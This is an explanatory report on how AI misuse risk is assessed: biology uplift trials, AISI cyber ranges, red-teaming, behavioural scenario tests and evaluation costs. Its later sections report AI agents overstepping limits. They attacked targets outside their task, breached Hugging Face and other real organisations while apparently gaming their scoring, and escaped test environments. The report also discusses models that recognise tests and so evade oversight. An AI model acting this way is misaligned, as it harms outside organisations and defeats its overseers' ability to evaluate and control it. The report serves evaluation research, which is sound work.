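A trial's statistical power is the chance that it finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Suppose AI doubles the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. With *n* people in each group and true completion rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the standard error of the gap is

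SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 77 people in each group, this is about 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. By the usual two-sided test, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here means about 9 points, or seven extra successes. The true gap is only 6.6 points, so the trial would need some luck to find it. The power is approximately

power ≈ Φ((p₂ − p₁)/SE − 1.96)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. This works out as Φ(1.38 − 1.96), or about 28 percent. Such a trial would therefore miss a real doubling nearly three times in four. Hong and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, 36 percent, for a doubling of the odds, partly because they used a one-sided test that looks only for improvement.

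The same reasoning gives the number of people needed in each group for 80 percent power:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₂ − p₁)²

For a doubling from 6.6 percent, that is about 320 people in each group, or four times as many as took part.

The trial had low statistical power because the work was harder than the researchers and forecasters had expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish, and about 75 people per group are enough to detect a gap that large. Specialists and superforecasters in a companion survey gave lower estimates of 12 and 27 percent, but these were still far too high.

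An approximate 95 percent interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. This interval just includes a doubling, which would add 6.6 points, but excludes the 10-point increase that Righetti assumed when estimating the risk of an engineered epidemic. Despite its low power, the trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the AI systems of mid-2025 did not help these novices as much as Righetti's hypothetical systems would, at least within eight weeks.

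Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real attack by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some steps and splitting the work into separate tasks. But they warn against treating the result as a worst case, since more skilful users or better software might get more out of the same systems.

### Bad advice and unpractised hands

Some people took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge, the kind gained only through practice, protects against novices with AI. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a different explanation. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the AI systems.

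They looked closely at the DNA task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, which they could do on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the bench. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 33 people used the right pieces in their final attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate at the bench might therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41 percent, instead of 12 in 56, or 21 percent.

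The higher figure is an upper estimate because people who found the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of the others might have failed even with the right pieces. Still, the AI systems clearly gave a lot of bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the systems would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

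Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If so, a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. But better advice does not necessarily lead to better laboratory work, and no one seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current systems.

### Uplift on a computer

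Trials are easier to run when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

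The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison between novices is stronger, though not as rigorous as the laboratory trial. Only 10 people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could all program, worked on the long technical problems, and most completed just one.

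The AI systems often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, novices with AI scored 28 percent, while recent AI systems working alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times. Newer models may explain some of that gap, but Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with the models their own participants used. Novices evidently don't always recognise a good answer or know what to ask next, so a system's own score can overstate what a beginner would achieve with it. This gap offers some protection, but it could disappear as people get used to working with AI.

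The improvement is much larger than in the laboratory, where the estimate was about 1.4 per task. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but one would expect this difference if AI helps more with finding an answer than with carrying it out. An assessor who uses the on-screen figure for a whole attack assumes that the physical steps improve just as much.

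### Red teams and tabletop exercises

Specialists can act out a scenario without running a full laboratory trial or breaking into a network. They can red-team an AI system or hold a tabletop exercise, in which participants take roles, such as attackers and officials, and talk through how events would unfold.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes an early RAND exercise that combined elements of both. Small teams posed as attackers and planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using an AI system. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because its AI systems were much weaker than current ones. Hong and colleagues list it among the studies that tested planning on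 paper rather than laboratory work.

Red-teaming suits questions that nobody can fully specify in advance. An expert can follow up on a surprising answer, which a benchmark can't do. OpenAI combined public and private benchmarks with expert assessments when it judged Astra's cybersecurity ability. But two teams of experts may take quite different approaches and reach different conclusions. Without a comparison group, they also can't measure how much the AI added, because an expert may have supplied much of the skill.

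### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an AI system can attempt a multi-step attack without touching real systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) at first used public hacking puzzles, each of which tests a single skill. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and mostly left out the monitoring that an attacker would have to avoid.

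One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines divided into four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The AI system starts with a foothold in the network and must get through the rest without help. Assessors record how many steps it completes and limit each run to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

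In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The step count gives assessors useful information about systems that never finish, as progress through the smaller laboratory steps did in the biology trial.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, double the earlier version's success rate. If both versions were equally good, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the newer version's success on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It finished 3 of 10 attempts there, and AISI says no model had solved that range before.

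A system can go from rarely finishing a long attack to usually finishing it without becoming much better at any single step. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a system would need to succeed at each step 96.3 percent of the time to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4 percent of the time to finish 6 in 10. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a system can often retry one that fails, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

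Ranges also help assessors compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with models that stay on their developers' computers. On "The Last Ones", the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison matters because a developer can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

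### A harder range and what it left out

Both early ranges were small, undefended networks with a route the designers had planned. In May, AISI warned that the results did not show how AI would perform against defended systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security and no deliberate way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported.

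AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

| Range | Date of result | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
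|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

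Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models went beyond repeating known techniques by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took a little over five.

The range still differed from a real network in several ways. Its machines had automatic protection, but there were no human or AI defenders to notice an intrusion and respond. It had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on, and no real users or neglected old systems. AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and OpenAI's safeguards were off too. Some of these differences make the attack easier than a real one, but the lack of users to trick and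 old systems with known faults would normally make it harder.

A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access than AISI intended. They still had no login details, but they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the models can get into such a network from outside. AISI plans to correct this and to run tests that start both inside and outside the network.

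AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since a larger budget, better software or a human partner could improve their performance. But a real attack could be less likely to succeed than the results suggest, because real defenders might stop it. Similarly, the deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the test doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. But he also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

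The most important open question is probably whether the models could avoid detection. Irregular, a security-testing company that works with AI developers and governments, tested this skill separately. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent on isolated tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting faults, but only 52 percent on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51 percent on evasion, so the newer model barely improved on the skill that an undefended range doesn't test. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with Zero Energy unless the two organisations mean different things by "hardened", which seems likely.

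Zero Energy reached saturation the first time AISI used it. All 12 runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 74 to 100 percent. The designers had overestimated how long the test would take to saturate, whereas the organisers of the biology trial had underestimated how hard their tasks were. Both mistakes came from predicting difficulty before anyone had tried the test, and they made the results less informative.

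### Making a scenario repeatable

Red-team exercises are hard to repeat, and puzzle benchmarks are hard to relate to real attacks. Irregular tries to avoid both problems with a set of scenarios that every system attempts under the same rules. Its *CyScenarioBench* explains that the designers first study a real incident and record the attackers' decisions and the obstacles they met. The designers turn these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to the attacker's goal and what each step requires. Then they build a new simulated organisation in which a system can try those routes.

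The tests have three levels:

| Level | What the system attempts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A single action, such as adjusting a piece of code | No planning or adaptation |
| Path | A sequence of steps along one branch of the attack tree | Covers only part of an operation |
| Campaign | A full attack with several possible routes | Hard to design, and leaks would spoil it |

Assessors can compare the levels to see whether a system fails because it lacks a skill or because it can't combine the skills it has. A system might write good code and analyse a network correctly but lose track of which passwords open which machines. Irregular records such failures, along with mistaken steps and unproductive plans. Some scenarios include monitoring software that reacts to the attack, or simulated employees who may fall for a deceptive message. These features supply some of what AISI's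 early ranges left out.

Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so outsiders can't check whether they are realistic or fairly scored, as with FrontierMath's hidden problems. Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces real defences and human behaviour, that its measurements of how errors build up are still rough, and that it does not yet properly cover several AI systems working together.

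Irregular also wants to measure how much AI could help people with little skill carry out attacks. But a test in which an AI system completes an attack alone shows only the system's own ability. Zhang and colleagues found that novices often do worse with AI than the AI does by itself, so measuring uplift would still require a trial with people. This difference will matter less if AI systems become able to run whole attacks alone, because the novice will only have to start the attack.

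### Testing what a system does unasked

The tests described so far measure what a system can do when someone gives it a goal. Other staged scenarios test how a system behaves when it has an opportunity to break a rule, deceive someone or go beyond its instructions. A system that is able to attack a company may never do so unless asked, and another may cause harm while pursuing a harmless goal.

AISI found an example of the second kind in September 2026, when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

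Astra's higher rate may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness to exceed its instructions, because the figures count only completed attacks. If both models tried in 30 percent of runs, but one succeeded nearly every time and the other one time in five, the results would look much like these. Assessors would also have to count attempts to separate willingness from ability. For estimating harm, though, completed attacks matter most, and those were more than four times as common with Astra.

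Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, built a system that generates large numbers of behavioural scenarios. They sorted the behaviours of concern into seven categories, including deception, gaming safety tests and undermining human control. One AI program drafts a situation that might elicit the behaviour. In a business setting, for instance, the model might be able to earn a reward by reporting success on unfinished work. A second program checks that the situation is realistic, requires real thought and differs from earlier ones. Other programs write the final prompt and two checklists, one for the model's answer and one for its written reasoning.

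The team produced more than 1,000 scenarios and tried them on 11 open-weight models. Rates of the risky behaviour ranged from 14.45 to 72.72 percent. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every scenario to be tempting. The checklist results also depend on who applies the checklists. An AI judge may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if the rest is harmful. Anthropic raised this problem in a November 2026 paper on safety testing, according to Business Standard.

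#### One prompt or a whole conversation

Kumarage and colleagues use a single prompt for each scenario. Anthropic argues in its paper that such tests can miss what happens as a conversation develops. In its example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a partner with money. Each question sounds harmless, but together they show an intention to exploit someone. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, so that each question can build on the previous answers, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

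If one failed turn counts as failing the whole conversation, longer conversations fail more often. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of failing at each turn will fail about 33 percent of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.98²⁰). Assessors therefore have to use conversations of the same length when they compare models. Failing a conversation for one bad turn makes sense when a single dangerous answer is enough to cause harm. It would be too harsh for minor faults, which is another reason to grade failures by severity.

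The paper also criticises refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score, although a person in distress may need sympathy and information about where to get help. Anthropic wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. Counting both would give a fairer picture of the model's behaviour, but not of its dangerous abilities.

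#### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Kumarage and colleagues found that newer generations of some models did much better on their scenarios than older ones. Developers may have made the models safer, or, as Kumarage and colleagues consider possible, the models may have become better at spotting tests. The scores don't show which explanation is correct, because either would produce the same improvement.

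As precautions, the team never mentioned a test in its prompts and let the model decide freely what to do instead of choosing from a list. The team also made the problems complicated enough that a model should need to work them out in writing, where assessors can look for deceptive plans. This probably catches some cases, but earlier research has shown that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines its answer, so a model could recognise the test without writing that down.

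OpenAI now requires a model to pass a behavioural evaluation before the company's own staff may use it. A pass is much weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is facing this evaluation. OpenAI also monitors what its models do afterwards, including their written reasoning, which gives the company a second chance to notice bad behaviour in conditions that no longer resemble a test.

### When a test reaches real systems

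Making a test more realistic should make it harder for an AI system to recognise as a test and more informative about real attacks. It also makes organisers' mistakes more dangerous. If the barriers around the test fail, a system with hacking tools and a goal might reach real computers and do more damage than one answering quiz questions could.

AI agents attacked real organisations during testing several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that it had set up incorrectly,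 as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Agents that left their test environments also attacked Australia's health ministry and US government websites, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

These cases are failures of containment, but they are also evidence about the AI systems. In the Hugging Face case, the agents harmed an outside organisation while pursuing a goal they had been given in the test, which is the kind of behaviour that behavioural scenarios are designed to detect. But the incidents were not designed as experiments, and an assessor can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many similar evaluations passed without trouble.

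Assessors can reduce the danger by cutting the test off from the internet, watching it run and stopping it when something unexpected happens. Anthropic's November paper recommends restricted environments and live monitoring for high-risk tests. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his company's agents try to get out of the cloud systems they run on, so a barrier adequate for last year's models may not hold for the next ones.

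AISI gave the models no internet access during the Zero Energy runs. When the set-up error gave them extra access, they could use it only inside the simulation, so this made the result less accurate but harmed nobody. The isolation also made the test less realistic, since a real attacker could look things up and download tools. A system that fails on an isolated range might succeed with an internet connection, and assessors have to allow for that before they treat the failure as evidence of safety.

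## What each method costs in money, time and expertise

Assessors pay once to build an assessment and again each time they apply it to another AI system. A benchmark needs authors and reviewers before anyone can use it, but each later run costs little beyond computing time. An uplift trial needs new participants for every system. To compare the methods, an assessor can work out a cost per model:

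cost per model = F/N + r

where *F* is the cost of building the assessment, *N* the number of models it serves before it goes out of date, and *r* the cost of applying it to one more model.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this table are invented.

| Method | F | N | r | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $300,000 | 40 | $4,000 | $11,500 |
| Scenario model | $200,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
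| Uplift trial | $600,000 | 1 | Included in F | $600,000 |

The trial costs twice as much to build as the benchmark but about 52 times as much for each AI model tested. When a new AI system comes out, the assessor can reuse a scenario model and update only the numbers that depend on AI, because the attackers, targets and steps stay much the same. A trial's result goes out of date when the tested system does.

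*N* is hard to predict. The benchmark would cost $64,000 per model if it saturated after five models, and the scenario model would cost $10,000 per model if it lasted for 40 models instead of 10. Even a trial can sometimes be used for several models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running large studies periodically to judge the risk from AI systems in general, then applying the results to representative models. A trial that covered six similar systems would cost $100,000 per system. This saving depends on the untested assumption that all six help novices about equally.

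Scenario models like SaferAI's also need benchmark scores as inputs, so their *r* has to include a benchmark run unless someone else has already published a suitable score.

### Why benchmark runs are getting more expensive

The price of a benchmark run depends mainly on how many tokens the model reads and writes and what each token costs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the two for three benchmarks, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock mathematics contest and SWE-bench Verified. To find out how the price of a given score changed, they fitted the equation

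ln(price) = a + b × ln(score/(1 − score)) + c × t

where *t* is time in years. With the score held fixed, the price changes by a factor of e^c each year. Among models that offered the best score for their price, a given score became roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. The uncertainty is large, especially for SWE-bench Verified, where the 90 percent interval runs from a 32-fold yearly fall to a modest rise.

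Over the same period, the cost of running the best-performing model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends are possible because better scores can require far more computation. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much computation, the run costs ten times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-setting models for each benchmark, so projecting these rates far ahead would be unwise. Across all the models they studied, the cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or rose. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified was roughly constant, although running it on some models cost thousands of dollars.

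Risk assessors usually have to test the newest system, so the rising price matters more to them than the falling one. If *r* in the invented example tripled every year, the benchmark's cost per model would rise from $11,500 to $19,500 after one year and $43,500 after two. A scenario model that used the same benchmark would also cost more.

### Bills for agents and for people

Costs can be especially high for agents, which work through a task in many steps and may run programs and check the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public leaderboard, HAL, that lists each agent's cost beside its accuracy. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that it cost about $40,000 to run 21,730 attempts at tasks for HAL, using nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages less than $2 per attempt, but one run of a leading model on the GAIA benchmark can cost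 $2,829.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of roughly $800 in fees for testing one agent on eight benchmarks. The software around the model can greatly change this cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33 in a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups.

Published costs are only a rough guide, and some costs are not public. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated agents' costs from the tokens they had used and found that some leaderboard figures were off by a factor of as much as 11.7. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, lacks the detail needed to track the cost of each run. Gundlach and colleagues complain that private testing companies hide their benchmark costs or make them hard to find.

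Assessors who want a human score for comparison also have to pay people. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered participants $150 each for four and a half hours of mathematics, and the top performers a share of $10,000 in prizes. For a hypothetical 40 participants, that would total $16,000. These payments count toward *F*, because assessors can compare every later model with the same human scores.

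### What a spending limit can hide

Assessors can control *r* by limiting how much a model may spend. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that allows each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours for each. A full run therefore costs at most $20,400. GPT-6 Astra's run cost roughly $20,000 because it ran out of budget on every problem except the two it solved.

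Epoch AI then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more problems. All of Astra's attempts together cost more than $220,000. Its successful attempts at those three problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so all of them would have failed under the $300 limit. A $700 limit would have allowed at least one success on each problem, but it would have raised the maximum cost of a full run to $47,600. Even then, Astra would probably have failed to solve some of the three if it had tried each only once, because it succeeded in only 4 of its 10 attempts at them.

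AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the leading systems appear to improve. Earlier results, which AISI published in March 2026, suggested that tests with modest limits understate what models can do in cybersecurity. A low score from a tightly limited run is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if the attackers in the risk scenario have plenty of money.

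### Trials, ranges and red teams

The Forum gives typical durations for some kinds of assessment but no prices. Developers can finish a relative capability assessment, which relies mostly on automated benchmarks, within days. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a worrying threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results raise new questions. The Forum gives no duration for threat simulations, which it calls "extremely resource intensive".

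The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, and had 153 participants. It would have needed about 640 to reliably detect a doubling in the completion rate. If the hypothetical $600,000 trial had 153 participants and costs rose in proportion to their number, a trial with 640 would cost about $2.5 million. A developer that wants to release a model within weeks can't wait for a new trial of this kind, whatever its budget.

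A cyber range is slow to build but needs no participants, so its costs are more like a benchmark's. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. For an earlier range, it limited each run to 100 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, ten such runs would cost at most $5,000. But Zero Energy reached saturation on its first use, so unless AISI's planned changes make it harder, AISI will have done five months of work to test very few systems.

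Red-teaming costs less to set up, but specialists have to repeat much of the work for every new system. In another invented example, five experts each spend 80 hours at $200 an hour, which costs $80,000 per system.

The table collects the documented costs and durations.

| Item | Cost or duration | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Running the best-performing model on a benchmark | Rising 3 to 18 times a year | Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025 |
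| Reaching a fixed benchmark score | Falling 5 to 10 times a year | Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025 |
| One agent on eight benchmarks | Median of about $800 | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, March 2026 |
| 242 agent runs | About $46,000 | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, March 2026 |
| HAL: nine models, nine benchmarks | About $40,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, April 2026 |
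| One model on FrontierMath Erdős | Up to $300 per problem, about $20,000 in total | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| All of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the same problems | More than $220,000 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Human comparison on FrontierMath | $150 per person, plus $10,000 in prizes | Epoch AI, undated |
| Relative capability assessment | Within days | Frontier Model Forum, undated |
| Bottleneck assessment near a threshold | A few days to a couple of weeks | Frontier Model Forum, undated |
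| Laboratory uplift trial | Eight weeks, 153 participants | Hong and colleagues, 2026 |
| Building the Zero Energy range | Five months | AISI, December 2026 |
| Expert estimates for one risk scenario | Up to a month of part-time work per expert | Murray and colleagues, 2025 |

### The experts' workload

A quantitative scenario model takes a lot of time from people who understand both AI and the kind of attack being modeled. SaferAI's model of ransomware against a small firm has ten factors, and the experts considered five benchmark tasks for each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains that a full round therefore requires 50 estimates from every expert. With nine experts and two rounds, the total is as many as 900 estimates, each with four numbers and a written explanation.

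Murray and colleagues say that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work. A "model" here means one scenario, not one AI system, so this work is part of *F*. Assessors can reuse the estimates for later AI systems until the benchmark or the scenario goes out of date.

If a month of part-time work meant 40 hours at $150 an hour, both invented figures, nine experts would cost $54,000 for one scenario and $486,000 for all nine. The same group would need up to nine months to cover every scenario. Recruiting experts may be harder than paying them, since only nine of the 43 SaferAI approached took part. SaferAI also needed other people to choose the scenarios, review the baselines and lead the discussions.

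To reduce the workload, the SaferAI team doesn't ask for new estimates of any step that already succeeds at least 85 percent of the time without AI. This causes little error for a single step, because AI could multiply its chance of success by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18. But if a scenario had three such steps, the model could leave out an increase of up to 63 percent in the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

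SaferAI also links each factor to only one benchmark. With two benchmarks of five tasks each, experts would have to consider 25 combinations for every factor, or 250 estimates per round for ten factors. Using one benchmark avoids this work, but the estimates can't reflect abilities that only a second benchmark would reveal.

### Using fewer tasks

According to the Forum, developers may run part of a benchmark first and the rest only if the first results come close to an area of concern. Suppose the invented benchmark has 400 tasks and costs $4,000 to run. Using only 100 tasks would reduce the cost of a run to $1,000, but the cost per model would only fall from $11,500 to $8,500, because the cost of building the benchmark would stay the same. For a system that solves half the tasks, the standard error of its score would double from 2.5 to 5 percentage points.

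The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* finds that testing only medium-difficulty tasks can underestimate the full benchmark's cost. It would also leave out the hardest tasks, which may be the ones that reveal a dangerous new ability.

Researchers have proposed ways to choose a smaller set of tasks that still ranks systems in the same order. This is useful for a leaderboard but not enough for a capability threshold, because a ranking doesn't show whether any system has crossed it. Selecting tasks from past results is also risky when few results are available. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* had only 13 to 38 agents for each of its HAL benchmarks and acknowledges that this makes any such selection less reliable.

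SaferAI asks its experts about only a subset of a benchmark's tasks to save their time. The team picks tasks at regular intervals along a difficulty ranking, then swaps a task for its neighbour if the neighbour would add a new skill. Each expert makes 50 estimates per round, instead of the 400 needed to cover all 40 tasks in a benchmark. However, the team has to guess what happens between the five levels of difficulty.

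### Letting AI do the experts' work

Simulated experts can produce thousands of estimates without months of human work. The estimates still take computing time, so SaferAI used five simulated experts, compared with 50 in an earlier study. It also dropped the second round of estimates after early trials showed that another round hardly changed their quality.

The main drawback of replacing human experts with AI is that its estimates match theirs less closely for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. It might therefore work better to have people estimate the quantities and AI the probabilities. If three of the ten factors were quantities, each person would make 15 estimates per round instead of 50. But the close agreement on probabilities was found in a single scenario and may not hold for others.

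AI can also write the scenarios. Kumarage and colleagues used it to produce more than 1,000 behavioural tests. If an expert needed four hours to write each test, at a hypothetical $150 an hour, 1,000 tests would cost $600,000. Using AI saves money, but an AI system that drafts a scenario and another that checks it may overlook the same things, so people still need to inspect at least a sample. Generating text also does not reduce the cost of a laboratory or a complex simulated network.

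Expert review is hardest to do without when every later result depends on it. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who selected the problems, then reviewed each translation, because a mistake could have allowed a proof of the wrong statement to count as a solution.

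Lean also saves the cost of having mathematicians mark the answers, but it makes the test harder for the AI system. In Epoch AI's example, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines of code to express in Lean. A system could find a correct proof and still fail because it spent its $300 before finishing the translation.

### Sharing the cost

If several developers use the same test facility, they spread *F* over more models. If a cyber range costs $1 million to build, the building cost per model is $500,000 when one developer tests two models on it, but $100,000 when five developers test two each. The cost of the runs is extra in both cases. Testing everyone's models there also makes the results easier to compare, because developers who run the same benchmark separately may score it in different ways.

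Sharing has drawbacks. A common range can't fit every developer's risk scenarios equally well, and any fault in it affects all the results at once, as the set-up error in Zero Energy did. Having more users also makes the tasks or their solutions more likely to leak. Even without a leak, a public benchmark can become outdated quickly. By 29 October 2026, about two months after Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned the solutions in training, but later models might have, so a fair comparison with them may have to leave those problems out.

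Whoever pays for the tasks may also keep control of them. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of the original FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI may test any company's models on these problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

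## Who can run them: developers, governments and outside auditors

An assessor with enough money can rent a laboratory or build a simulated network, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model, or a copy of it without safeguards. Most outside assessors therefore need the cooperation of the companies they assess.

### What an assessor needs besides money

Anyone can run most benchmarks on a released model through its public interface, but measuring the model's full ability requires a version without the safety filters. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that such access also makes a reassuring result more convincing. If evaluators with extra access can't get dangerous help from a model, ordinary users probably can't either.

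White-box access lets an evaluator examine the model's internal computations or train it further. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, tests through an interface can't reliably find abilities that a model is suppressing, or hazardous knowledge that its developer tried and failed to remove. Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, wants white-box access because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

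*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* adds "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, documents, training data and internal test results, which help an auditor decide what to test. Evaluators with embedded access also work alongside the developer's staff and can examine its live systems.

Developers limit outside evaluators' access mainly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators have secrets too, since a private benchmark loses much of its value once the developer has seen the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an arrangement has to protect both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's trial of cryptographically secure computing environments for private benchmarks. This approach should suit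 a fixed list of questions better than red-teaming, in which a specialist has to read each answer before asking the next question.

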